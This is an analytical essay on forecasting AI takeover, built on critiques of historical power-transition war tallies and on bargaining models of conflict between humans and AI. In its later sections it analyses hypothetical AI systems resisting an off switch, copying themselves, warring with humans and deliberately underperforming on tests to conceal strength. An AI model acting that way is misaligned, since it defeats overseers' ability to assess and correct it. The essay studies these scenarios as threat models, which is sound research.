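The 21% figure has its own reference class problem. UK AISI says its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses these models. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists, notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple design choices. To base a forecast on the 21%, a forecaster would have to decide which tests most resemble the future use of much more capable systems. Forecasters who use great-power wars have to make a similar judgement, but researchers can at least run more tests of AI systems.

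### The outside view's record on AI

Defenders of the outside view would reply that people with detailed knowledge of a case have often been wrong about it. Kahneman and Lovallo found that planners neglect the record of similar projects, and Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe resemble a plan, so his forecast may have the same weakness. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-authored the study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, found in his tournaments that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate.

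Most of the questions in Tetlock's forecasting tournament had an answer within about a year, and similar events had often happened before. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead. His results are therefore a better reason to use base rates when forecasting next year's elections than when forecasting AI takeover by 2070.

Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" had come to cover many different methods, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts or crowds, correcting for one's own biases, and distrusting any idea that sounds strange. Evidence that one of these works does not show that the others do, so he recommended naming the method instead. In this debate, people use the term for Tetlock's base rates, the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly, and the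 tally of sixteen rivalries, but the evidence for Tetlock's base rates does not support the other two.

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. Before its study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts forecast risks to humanity. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to AI test results that later occurred.

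These errors are evidence against assuming that AI will progress as slowly as most technologies. They are not equally strong evidence against every method on Kokotajlo's list, because extending AI's own recent trend is also a kind of outside view. The forecasts concerned results on AI tests, so the errors are not direct evidence about conflict. A superforecaster who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve could still be right that humans would contain a system that sought power.

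The errors affect takeover forecasts indirectly, through Carlsmith's early steps. If a forecaster now treats his first two steps as certain and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of takeover by 2070 rises from 5.4% to about 10%. The third and fourth steps depend on how AI systems behave, which researchers can keep testing. Nobody has a track record on the fifth, because humans and AI systems have never fought over who governs.

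## Which transitions count and how they are coded

The record of past wars could help most in forecasting what would happen if humans and AI systems came into open conflict, because that is where we have the least evidence about AI. How much it helps depends partly on whether Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases is sound. Critics dispute his reading of several cases and point to others he left out. They also argue that even a perfect list of transitions could not show that transitions make war more likely.

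Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argued at length against the tally in a 2020 book, which DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Roundtable XII-2*. Allison's team had used a history of great-power wars by Jack Levy, one of the reviewers, to find its cases, but Levy accepts many of Chan's criticisms.

### Five disputed cases

A case belongs on the list only if one power was rising fast enough to threaten the other, and a war supports Allison's argument only if that rise helped cause it. At least five of the sixteen cases are disputable on these points or on the outcome.

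Allison counts the rivalry between Portugal and Spain as peaceful, although by the Belfer Center's own account Castile and Aragon fought Portugal for five years in the 1470s over the Castilian throne. That war falls outside the case because Allison dates Spain's challenge to the 1490s, when Columbus's voyages made Spain a rival for overseas empire. A historian who dated it to 1469, when a royal marriage joined Castile and Aragon, would code the case as a war. Allison's date is the better one, because before 1492 Spain's overseas empire reached no farther than the Canary Islands. The coding also depends on when the case ends, since a Spanish army invaded Portugal during a succession crisis in 1580 and Spanish kings held the Portuguese crown for the next sixty years.

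In the Crimean War of 1853–56, Allison casts Russia as the rising power and Britain and France as the ruling ones. Russia's army was larger than theirs combined, but it lost to them on its own territory, and the Belfer Center concludes that the war exposed the weakness behind Russia's apparent rise. If a case requires a real shift in power, this one probably doesn't qualify. It could still count if fear matters as much as strength, but then the list should also include powers whose rise people mistakenly feared without going to war, such as Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States. It is also doubtful that Russia's rise was the main cause of the war. Britain and France fought largely because they thought the Ottoman Empire might collapse and leave Russia in control of the eastern Mediterranean, so the decline of a third state mattered at least as much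 as Russia's growth.

Germany had overtaken Britain in industry by 1913, when it produced 14.8% of the world's manufactures against Britain's 13.6%. But Levy argues that Allison is wrong to present the First World War as a struggle between the two. Their naval race was largely over by 1912, Germany had turned its attention back to the Continent, and relations had improved. Russia was the rising power German leaders feared most. Allison's team calls the rivalry between Germany and Russia a second Thucydides Trap but still lists Germany as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one.

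If the case were coded as Germany against Russia, the outcome would still be war, but Germany, the power that wanted to fight early, would be the established power. The change would not add a victory for the rising side, since Russia collapsed in 1917. Levy also concedes to Allison that German strength helped bring Britain into the war. Britain had tried for centuries to stop any state from dominating the Continent, because such a state could then challenge it at sea.

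Japan's economy in 1941 was roughly a fifth the size of the United States', far below the 80% that Organski and Kugler required before calling two powers equal. Allison can include the case because he also counts contests for regional leadership, and Japan was becoming the strongest power in East Asia. Levy objects that Allison's tally combines regional and global contests, which may carry different risks of war. The case is also hard to fit to the pattern because Japan, the supposed rising power, had a motive that theorists usually attribute to a declining one. It attacked after the United States had cut off vital raw materials. Its oil stocks were shrinking and the Americans were building a much larger navy, so Japanese leaders expected to become weaker if they waited.

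The Cold War is one of Allison's four peaceful cases, but whether the Soviet Union ever came close to overtaking the United States depends on the measure. By most estimates its output never much exceeded half of America's. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, points out that a widely used index of national power shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States just before the Soviet collapse. The index gives weight to steel, energy use, population and the size of armies, which Chan considers poor guides to power since the Second World War.

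These disputes don't all move the rate in the same direction. Counting the war of the 1470s would raise it to thirteen wars in sixteen cases (81%). Dropping Russia in 1853, Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union, on the ground that none was close to overtaking its rivals, would leave ten wars in thirteen cases (77%).

The rate falls much further if a war counts only when the shift between the two named powers was a main cause. This excludes the Crimean War and the wars of 1914 and 1941, leaving nine in sixteen (56%). If the shift can be between any great powers, the 1914 war still counts because of Russia, and the rate is ten in sixteen (63%). Both figures may be too high, because critics have examined the causes of these three wars more closely than those of the other nine.

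### Cases missing from the list

Scholars disagree on which transitions took place. Levy reports that Chan's book calls the handover from Britain to the United States the one clear power transition in history. Levy adds two from the seventeenth century, when England replaced the Dutch Republic as the leading commercial and naval power and France replaced Spain as the leading power in continental Europe.

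Allison's list includes the wars between England and the Dutch, but the Belfer Center says that Dutch supremacy survived them. Levy looks at a longer period, in which England eventually won. The list has no separate entry for the contest between France and Spain, who fought from 1635 to 1659, though the case file mentions the conflict briefly.

Chan says Allison also omits the series of wars that Western powers fought against China's declining Qing dynasty, including the Opium Wars. This omission is particularly hard to justify, because Allison treats Qing China as a ruling power when Japan defeated it in 1895 but leaves out its defeat by Britain half a century earlier. Chan also names the Spanish-American War of 1898, between an obviously rising power and a declining one. Adding these two cases and the contest between France and Spain gives fifteen wars in nineteen cases (79%).

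But Chan also lists peaceful changes of rank that Allison leaves out. In recent decades Germany's economy has overtaken Russia's, Japan's has overtaken those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has overtaken all five. None of these nine pairs of countries went to war. Hanania makes a similar argument using changes in economic output since the mid-twentieth century. Adding Chan's nine pairs to Allison's original list gives 12 wars in 25 cases (48%).

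A defender of the list could say that these were not contests for leadership, because Japan and West Germany relied on American protection and Japan gained no power over France by passing it in output. The objection is good, but it also applies to Allison's sixteenth case, the rise of Germany relative to Britain and France in the 1990s, when all three were in NATO. If that case belongs on the list, several of Chan's do too.

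The starting date also affects which outcomes a forecaster sees. Lacey's work on rivalries goes back to Athens and Sparta and includes Rome and Carthage. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, an outcome much closer to a permanent loss of control than any in the four examples from Allison's list discussed earlier. Allison's list starts around 1500 and covers a period in which defeated great powers usually survived.

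### Why historians may miss peaceful transitions

The Belfer Center's search did not rule out selection bias, although the Center claims to have avoided it by collecting "the entire universe of cases." Its team searched history books for contests between rising and ruling powers, not a complete record of changes in national power. Historians write thousands of books about a rivalry that ends in a great war but may give only a few pages to one that fades away. The team could therefore have found every transition that historians had described as one and still have missed many that ended quietly.

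The size of this bias depends on how often historians overlook peaceful transitions. Allison's list has twelve wars and four peaceful transitions, so the odds of war are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If historians were half as likely to record a peaceful transition as a violent one, the true odds would be 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. If they were a quarter as likely, the chance would be 43%.

The dates on the list give some support to this suspicion. Allison lists nine rivalries between the Portuguese settlement of 1494 and the beginning of the twentieth century, all of which led to war. Three of his four peaceful cases come from the twentieth century, for which historians have much better economic statistics. Great powers may have become more peaceful, and nuclear weapons could explain two of those three cases, but it would be surprising if four centuries had passed without a single peaceful transition.

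*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) describes one rivalry that could fill part of the gap. From 1869 Russia expanded through Central Asia towards British India. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895. By the end of the century Russia was extending its railways towards the Afghan border, and British officials realised that Russia could soon move a huge army there. In 1907 the two governments reached a much larger settlement covering Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran, without having fought over any of them. Historians know this rivalry well as the Great Game, but Allison's only case with Russia as the rising power is the Crimean War.

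### The New York University replication

Students and faculty at New York University repeated Harvard's exercise in a study last updated in September 2025. They used the same variables and literature but found 21 cases instead of 16. Before calculating the rate of war, they removed three rivalries they considered mainly dynastic or religious, and so a poor guide to relations between the United States and China. That left 12 wars in 18 cases (67%). The rate for all 21 cases is between 57% and 71%, depending on how the three excluded rivalries ended.

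When NYU applied the same rule to Allison's list, it removed two cases, France against the Hapsburgs and France against Great Britain. Both had ended in war, so the rate of war fell to ten in fourteen (71%). But the rule is hard to apply consistently. NYU kept the Ottoman challenge to the Hapsburgs, although the fighting began over the Hungarian throne. It also kept Sweden's challenge, although the Swedish king raised money across Europe as the champion of the Protestants. Removing those two cases as well would lower the rate to eight in twelve (67%).

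The two studies' similar results only weakly confirm each other, because both teams relied on the same books. NYU's criticism of the definitions is more useful. Harvard's team never set a measurable test for when a power counts as rising or ruling, so careful researchers can read the same histories and produce different lists of transitions. NYU would also prefer to study the quality of relations between two states, since war is only the last stage of a worsening relationship. A forecaster of AI takeover would want to know whether the ruling power lost control, so that approach might be better suited to a study of diplomacy.

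### Why a list of transitions is not enough

A list of only transitions has no comparison group, even if it is complete. Suppose 75% of the transitions on it led to war. If similar rivals whose relative strength stayed the same also fought 75% of the time, the shift in power would have made no difference. If they fought 25% of the time, the shift would have tripled the risk.

The Belfer Center's count of wars does not supply this comparison. The center states that six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, which means that about 6% of wars arose from transitions, whereas the 75% is the share of transitions that led to war. Many of the other 89 wars involved states that had no prospect of leading even their own region, so transitions could account for very few wars even if every transition led to one.

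Looking only at great powers would remove most of these irrelevant wars. Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, cite Levy's count of 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 involving at least one great power. Of these, 64 had great powers on both sides. Even if historians established how many of the 64 followed a transition, they would only have another share of wars, and would still need to count the rivalries and the years in which great powers did not fight.

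Levy agrees with Chan that transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, since great powers have often fought without one and have sometimes gone through one peacefully. He adds that transitions could still make war much more likely, so this doesn't settle how important they are.

*The War Ledger* did supply a comparison group, but Chan objects to how Organski and Kugler chose their contenders. They left out the United States until shortly before the Second World War, which excluded the peaceful American overtaking of Britain. Adding that case would change their result from five wars in ten overtakings to five in eleven (45%).

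Levy replies that this case does little to weaken the theory, because the theory expects war only from dissatisfied challengers, and the United States was broadly satisfied with the British-led international order. But he acknowledges that researchers have no agreed measure of satisfaction. They have tried comparing states' alliances and the interest rates at which governments borrow, and both measures have met substantial objections. Without a good measure, researchers can too easily conclude that a rising power was satisfied just because it did not fight.

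Researchers also disagree about whether war comes before or after the challenger overtakes the leading power. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. After studying more cases, he and Kugler concluded that it attacks after overtaking, but later researchers in the same tradition have found that war becomes more likely before then. A researcher who counts wars on either side of the overtaking, without fixing a period in advance, can easily match a war to a transition.

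### Studies with a comparison group

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by looking at large numbers of states over many years, most of them peaceful. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined every pair of states between 1816 and 1965 and ranked the conditions that made war more likely. The most important was sharing a border, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. The absence of overwhelming superiority on one side ranked fifth, ahead only of the involvement of a major power.

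Bremer's result supports Organski and Kugler's claim that a large gap in strength helps keep the peace. Patrick Rhamey, another of Chan's reviewers, says research has consistently confirmed the link between parity and war. But in Bremer's ranking, parity matters less than geography, alliances and politics. The link also concerns how equal two states were, and two states can be equal for decades without either gaining on the other.

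*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) studies power shifts with a mathematical model and a statistical test. In the model, a predictable shift should have the same effect whether the rising state has 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength, so reaching equality has no special effect. The rising state is more willing to fight if it dislikes the existing arrangement and expects the war to do it little harm.

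Kim and Morrow conclude that transitions cannot be the direct cause of the largest wars, because no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, a transition may set off a small war, which then grows as other powers join. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. If they are right, counts of large wars reflect both the chance that a transition leads to fighting and the chance that the fighting spreads. Whether it spreads depends on alliances and on whether other powers have something at stake. Frendem and colleagues cite Kim and Morrow's work among several careful studies in which fast growth in output or military spending explained little about when wars began.

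Past growth may be the wrong thing to measure, since a preventive war depends on what leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) uses a statistical model's predictions of each state's future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. The paper finds that when a state's chance of winning a future war was predicted to increase, its rival became more likely to start a war against it, which directly supports the theory of preventive war. But according to Frendem and colleagues, the measure explains less than 1% of the variation in conflict.

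Variation explained is a misleading guide to the size of an effect when the outcome is rare, so the figure above does not mean that expected shifts hardly matter. In the invented example below, each observation is one pair of states in one year, and an expected shift makes war ten times as likely.

| | Observations | Wars | Chance of war in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift expected | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
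| No large shift expected | 95,000 | 95 | 0.1% |

Whether a shift is expected explains only about 0.3% of the variation in this example. Even in pairs with an expected shift, 99% of years pass without a war, so the information seldom helps predict what will happen in a particular year. Most of the wars also occur in pairs with no expected shift, because those pairs account for far more of the observations. Yet the tenfold increase in risk builds up over time. If the shift lasted twenty years, the chance of at least one war would be about 18%, compared with 2% for a pair with no expected shift.

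A small share of variation is equally consistent with a small effect, so the finding does not show that shifts are dangerous either. A forecaster needs to know how much an expected shift raises the probability of war. The example also helps explain why the results of statistical studies and historical tallies can seem so different. The studies usually estimate the risk in a single year, whereas each of Allison's cases covers a rivalry that could last for decades.

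Frendem and colleagues suggest another reason for the weak statistical results. In their model, the same conditions can lead a declining power that expects a long series of shifts in power either to go to war or to offer one generous settlement. If some governments fight and others settle, a study that averages over them will find only a weak link between shifting power and war.

### The war rate under four codings

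The table gives the war rate under four defensible rules. The last column shows how often the rising power fought and won, leaving out the two doubtful victories of the Ottomans and England.

| Rule | Wars | War rate | Rising power fought and won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list and coding | 12 of 16 | 75% | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| NYU's list, without mainly dynastic or religious rivalries | 12 of 18 | 67% | – |
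| Allison's list, counting a war only if the shift between the two named powers was a main cause | 9 of 16 | 56% | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Allison's list, plus the three wars and nine peaceful overtakings suggested by Chan and Levy | 15 of 28 | 54% | 8 of 28 (29%) |

The war rate drops by about twenty percentage points between the first row and the last, but the last column hardly changes. The rising power lost all three of the wars that the third rule removes and won all three that the fourth adds. Accepting Levy's view that England overtook the Dutch would raise the last column's figures to 38% on Allison's list and 32% on the longest one. The coding disputes therefore affect estimates of whether humans and AI would fight much more than estimates of whether they would fight and AI would win.

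## Whether the causes of transition wars apply to humans and AI

However critics recode Allison's list, its war rate can inform a forecast about AI only if the causes of those wars could also lead humans and AI to fight. Political scientists often study the causes of war with the bargaining model, which starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Two rivals should therefore normally be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting would. Researchers have found only a few explanations for why rivals fight anyway, and a forecaster can check whether each applies to AI.

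### Why rivals should prefer a deal

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two rational states almost always have some settlement available that both prefer to fighting. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), described war as a lottery in which the winner takes the whole prize minus whatever the fighting destroys.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the prize to each side. Any split that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize leaves both better off than war would.

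Both sides can prefer a deal to war even when the odds are uneven. If one side has an 80% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, fighting is worth 0.64 of the total to the stronger side and 0.16 to the weaker. Both then do better with any split that gives the stronger side between 0.64 and 0.84. Whatever the odds, the range of acceptable deals is as wide as the share that war would destroy. Equality is therefore not especially dangerous in this model, contrary to power transition theory.

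Deals can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, a side that puts its chances of winning at 90% expects 0.72 of the prize from fighting, and a side that puts its chances at 50% expects 0.40. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split can satisfy both.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a rival who boasted about its army, and Japan would have weakened its plan of attack by explaining it. Fearon stresses that disagreement does not by itself explain a war, because both sides would gain from comparing their evidence. They don't compare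 it because each can also gain by bluffing or keeping secrets.

The other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Some accounts, including *Conflict*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, also list prizes that the two sides cannot divide as a cause of war. Control over humanity's future might be such a prize. Powell argues that this too is a commitment problem. Rivals could always draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

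### How a shift in power breaks a deal

Suppose there are two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes and destroys 20% of each. The declining side has an 80% chance of winning now, so war now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to it.

If the declining side keeps the peace, it can receive at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. By the second period, its chance of winning has fallen to 20%. Fighting would then bring it only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the rising side has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to the declining side, and it does better by attacking at once.

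Both sides would be better off agreeing to give the declining side 0.7 in each period than going to war. The declining side would receive 1.4 in total and the rising side 0.6, while the rising side can expect only 0.32 from a war in the first period. But once the rising side had grown stronger, it could demand 0.84, and nobody could hold it to its promise.

A smaller shift makes a deal possible. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 50%, the second period is worth 0.4 to it, and peace can be worth as much as 1.4.

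These results depend on the assumptions that both sides know the true odds, are indifferent to risk and value later periods as much as the first, and that the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The example also follows Fearon in having the rising side set the terms after the shift. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offer instead, which improves its position because it only has to match what its rival could win by fighting. The table compares the two versions.

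| Periods | Declining side's later chance of winning | War now | Best peace if the rising side sets later terms | Best peace if the declining side sets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Two | 20% | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Three | 50% | 1.92 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Three | 20% | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.72 |

Under Powell's rule, the larger shift no longer causes war over two periods, but it does over three. A longer future makes war more likely because the rising side can be generous only until it has grown stronger, while the winner of a war benefits for the whole of that future. If the future is long and both sides care about it, Powell's version predicts war whenever the declining side's chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points in one step. Even the fall from 80% to 50% would then lead to war. A takeover would permanently decide who controls humanity's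 future, so the long version fits AI better than the two-period one.

Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the rivals would together lose by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size, and rivals can reach a bargain more easily during a series of small shifts than during one large one.

In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack later. People might therefore act against AI systems that had never threatened anyone.

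The theory explains less of the historical record than one might expect. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state should wait, because it will be stronger later, yet Germany and Japan went to war while they were rising. Jordan (2022), in *Rational Origins of Revisionist War*, goes further, saying that the rising state usually starts the major wars that occur during great-power transitions. If so, many of the wars Allison counts had some other cause, and finding a commitment problem between humans and AI would not alone justify using his full rate.

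Barnett's critics warned that AI systems might not wait either if they expected newer models to replace them soon. Such a system would be rising relative to humans but declining relative to its successor.

### Goldstein's case for expecting war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model to humans and AI and concludes that the model's reasons for peace would be unusually weak. The argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Such systems might form their own government, perhaps after first going on strike at the companies that use them. But they could also go to war without one by fighting as rebels inside existing countries, as rebels do in civil wars, which make up most wars today.

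Goldstein's first concern is that humans and AI would have little information about how a war between them would go. States can judge one another by the size of their armies, their familiar weapons and their past wars. But nobody has fought a war against AI, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into its chance of winning one. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on software, and developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals.

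Uncertainty need not cause a war if both sides are equally unsure, but Goldstein also gives reasons to expect them to disagree. Humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and both may bluff. Many people may also refuse to believe that AI could resist them. In the example above, if a government is certain of victory and AI systems correctly think the odds are even, the government expects 0.8 from fighting and the AI systems expect 0.4, so no deal is possible.

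People can test AI systems long before any conflict, which no state can do with a rival's army. However, an AI system that reasoned strategically might deliberately do badly on those tests, for the same reason that Japan hid its strength from Russia. Testing reduces the danger only if developers can detect when a system is doing badly on purpose.

The argument matches the historical theory most closely on power shifts. AI systems improve steadily as developers add data and computing power, and they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly. They might also begin to improve themselves. Any of these could change the odds of victory between humans and AI much faster than economic growth changes them between states.

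Humans and AI would bargain over some things that themselves shift power. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and one that won the right to improve itself would be stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise and compares the problem to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage in any later fighting.

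Powell reports a result of Fearon's that makes compromise look more likely. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the rising side keeps its demands just small enough for the other to give way. War requires a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version of the model, when fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war. An off switch could produce such a jump, because it either works or it doesn't. Gradual self-improvement might not, and humans could then make one concession after another without ever finding it worthwhile to fight, which could end in a takeover.

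Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AI would be hard to limit. Enemies often show some restraint, such as sparing civilians or not using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are lines so conspicuous that each side expects the other to recognise them. Examples include a coastline and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

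In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both would prefer a limited war, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. That expectation usually depends on symmetry, since an army that spares its enemy's cities hopes to protect its own. Humans and AI systems may lack this symmetry, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

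The lack of limits matters more for how far a war would escalate than for whether it would begin. It could make war much worse but also rarer, because two sides that expect a more destructive war have a stronger reason to make a deal. In the first two-period example, if war would destroy 60% of the prize instead of 20%, war now would be worth only 0.64 to the declining side, while peace could be worth up to 1.08. The main exception is a war in which humans would suffer nearly all the damage, since AI would then have little reason to avoid it.

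### If AI is far stronger

Goldstein limits the argument to AI roughly as powerful as humans because bargaining models do not apply when one side is vastly stronger. People who step on an ant-hill, for example, do not consider what they could lose in a war with the ants.

Suppose AI would win a war 99% of the time, and the fighting would destroy 1% of the prize. War is then worth about 98% of the prize to AI and 1% to humans. The two sides may still be able to make a deal, but it would leave humans with only 1% to 2% of the prize. Whether they fought would hardly affect who controlled the future.

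The rate of war between near-equals is weak evidence about a far stronger AI. In most of Allison's cases, either power could have lost a war, and his tally counts how often they fought anyway. Even Japan, with its much smaller economy, fought the United States for nearly four years. In none of the cases was one side a hundred times stronger, and with a gap that large, the chance of war is no longer a useful guide to the chance of takeover.

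At most, the rate applies to the time AI spends near parity with humans. Britain and Germany were rivals for decades before 1914, with many crises that could have led to war. A two-year transition would contain far fewer such crises, though the pressure to act in each would be greater.

### A bargain large enough to stop the rise

A declining power may be able to stop its rival's rise without a war. In a model by Frendem and colleagues, a rising state chooses in each period whether to spend its surplus on arms, which shifts the balance of power a little, or on something else. The declining state can appease its rival, making the smallest concession that avoids war each time while the rival keeps arming. Or it can offer a grand bargain, in which it concedes much more than it has to, provided the rival stops arming, and threatens war if the rival starts again.

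Both sides can gain from this. The rising state gets more than it could win by fighting and saves the cost of weapons, while the declining state stops losing power. The threat of war is believable only if many small shifts in power are still to come, because a declining state that discovers its rival arming has then lost only a little and can still fight to prevent the rest. If power shifted in a single step, the declining state would discover the change too late to prevent it.

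In this model, a grand bargain backed by the threat of war is possible only where war is also possible. So even a forecaster who knew everything about a shift in power might be unable to say whether it would lead to a bargain or to war.

British politics before the 1907 agreement with Russia shows how close settlement and war can be. In 1902 Edward Grey, who later negotiated the agreement as foreign secretary, called further piecemeal concessions "intolerable". He preferred a general settlement, and thought the alternative was to resist Russia everywhere in Asia, at a serious risk of war. In 1904, after Russian warships mistakenly fired on British fishing boats, several ministers wanted war. Under the 1907 agreement, Russia promised not to build railways in Britain's sphere of influence, and its foreign minister accepted that any Russian action in Afghanistan would be an act of war. Russia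 then dropped its plan for a railway to the Afghan border. Nobody knows how long the settlement would have lasted, because the Soviet government renounced the tsars' treaties in 1918.

A similar bargain with AI would be harder to keep. Britain could see a railway being built over several years, but people might not notice an AI system improving itself on computers they were not watching. They would also still need to be able to win a conflict after discovering the violation. Frendem and colleagues say their bargain fails if power shifts substantially and quickly for reasons the states do not control.

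Unlike Britain, people could at present stop their rival's rise, because companies and governments supply the chips, electricity and research that make AI more powerful. Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities for this reason. But a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. The most important agreement for now would therefore be among humans, and the history of bargains between states is more relevant to that agreement than to a deal with AI.

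AI systems might also agree to limits on their own strength. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give up some of its new power to avoid an attack. Chadefaux (2011) observes in *Bargaining over power* that states often do something like this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. An AI system would have a similar reason to accept an off switch if it expected people to shut it down otherwise, but people would need to know that it had no copies elsewhere.

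### AI as an enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), an essay that credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris, suggests that AI could solve the commitment problem. People can rely on contracts because the state punishes anyone who breaks them. Rival states have never trusted any authority with enough force to do the same for treaties. The essay argues that an AI system in control of weapons could be that authority, if there were strong guarantees that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely.

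AI systems might also check one another in ways that governments cannot. Rivals could inspect the numerical weights that determine how each other's systems behave, or their systems could jointly train a new one to enforce the deal. The essay concedes that inspecting a system's weights does not reveal how it will act, and that one party might secretly sabotage the new system. But it argues that an agreement needs only enough verification to be better than the alternatives, which could include war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

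In the comments, one reader objected that as the stakes rise, rivals may become so afraid of losing everything that they fight. To answer this, the essay would have to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the chance that someone takes everything. The author had already acknowledged that rapid change makes commitment harder, but expected higher stakes to also increase the pressure to negotiate. That does not answer the objection, because frightened rivals could respond to the same pressure by attacking.

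Timing makes the objection stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that secrecy and commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligent AI. Rivals would need the enforcer most during that period, when they would have the least reason to trust it. A related weakness, according to *Law Following AI 3*, is that states and companies can keep their promises only through the agents that act for them. AI agents that ignore the law could therefore undermine an agreement that both sides meant to keep.

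Another reader was more hopeful because gradual disempowerment depends on continuing competition. If AI enabled rivals to make lasting agreements, they could agree to limit that competition and keep people in charge.

The most important point for a forecast of AI takeover is that no enforcer would be neutral between humans and AI. An AI could, at least in principle, be a neutral third party between two rival states, but it would belong to one side if the rivals were humans and AI. The essay also expects the arrangement to leave military power permanently with a single AI system that has no external rivals. People would have ended war without a takeover if that system did what they wanted, but they would have handed over control voluntarily if it did not. The essay's proposal could therefore lower the probability of war while raising the probability of takeover.

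### How AI systems differ from states

The table compares states with AI systems on six points that affect whether they fight and whether they can make deals.

| | States | AI systems | Effect on the expected rate of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | A government can usually sign a treaty and make its citizens obey it | Many separate systems, some of them copies of one another | Unclear |
| Territory | Land, cities and borders | Data centres, mostly in human countries | Lowers it, but makes a war harder to limit |
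| Copying | Replacing an army takes years | A system can copy itself wherever there are suitable computers | Raises AI's willingness to fight and lowers humans' |
| Speed | Power shifts over decades | Power could shift within months | Raises it if humans can see the shift coming |
| Dependence | Most rivals can survive without each other | AI needs human industry, and people increasingly need AI | Lowers it while both sides need each other |
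| Design | Neither side creates the other | Humans build and train AI | Makes the comparison fail |

It is unclear whether unity makes war more likely, because a divided side finds it harder both to fight and to make peace. Thousands of AI systems with no common leader might never organise a war, but nobody could promise humanity that all of them would keep an agreement. Two of Goldstein's proposed remedies conflict on this point. One is to build AI systems that think in very different ways, which would make it harder for them to unite against people. The other is a democratic AI state, which would give people someone to negotiate with but would also provide the organisation that a war requires.

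Humans are divided too, and Powell shows that divisions within a state can cause wars. A faction may choose to fight if victory would help it stay in power, even when the country would be better off with a deal. Goldstein similarly warns that politicians might blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict as a distraction. Some human groups could also side with AI, as local allies sided with Cortés.

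Land has been one of the main things states fight over, and Bremer found that a shared border was the most important condition for war. AI systems might care little about land, which would remove a common cause of conflict. But they would still need electricity and chips, which take up space and resources that people also use. Goldstein suggests giving AI its own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. This might limit a war that had already begun, but the territory would also give them something new to fight over.

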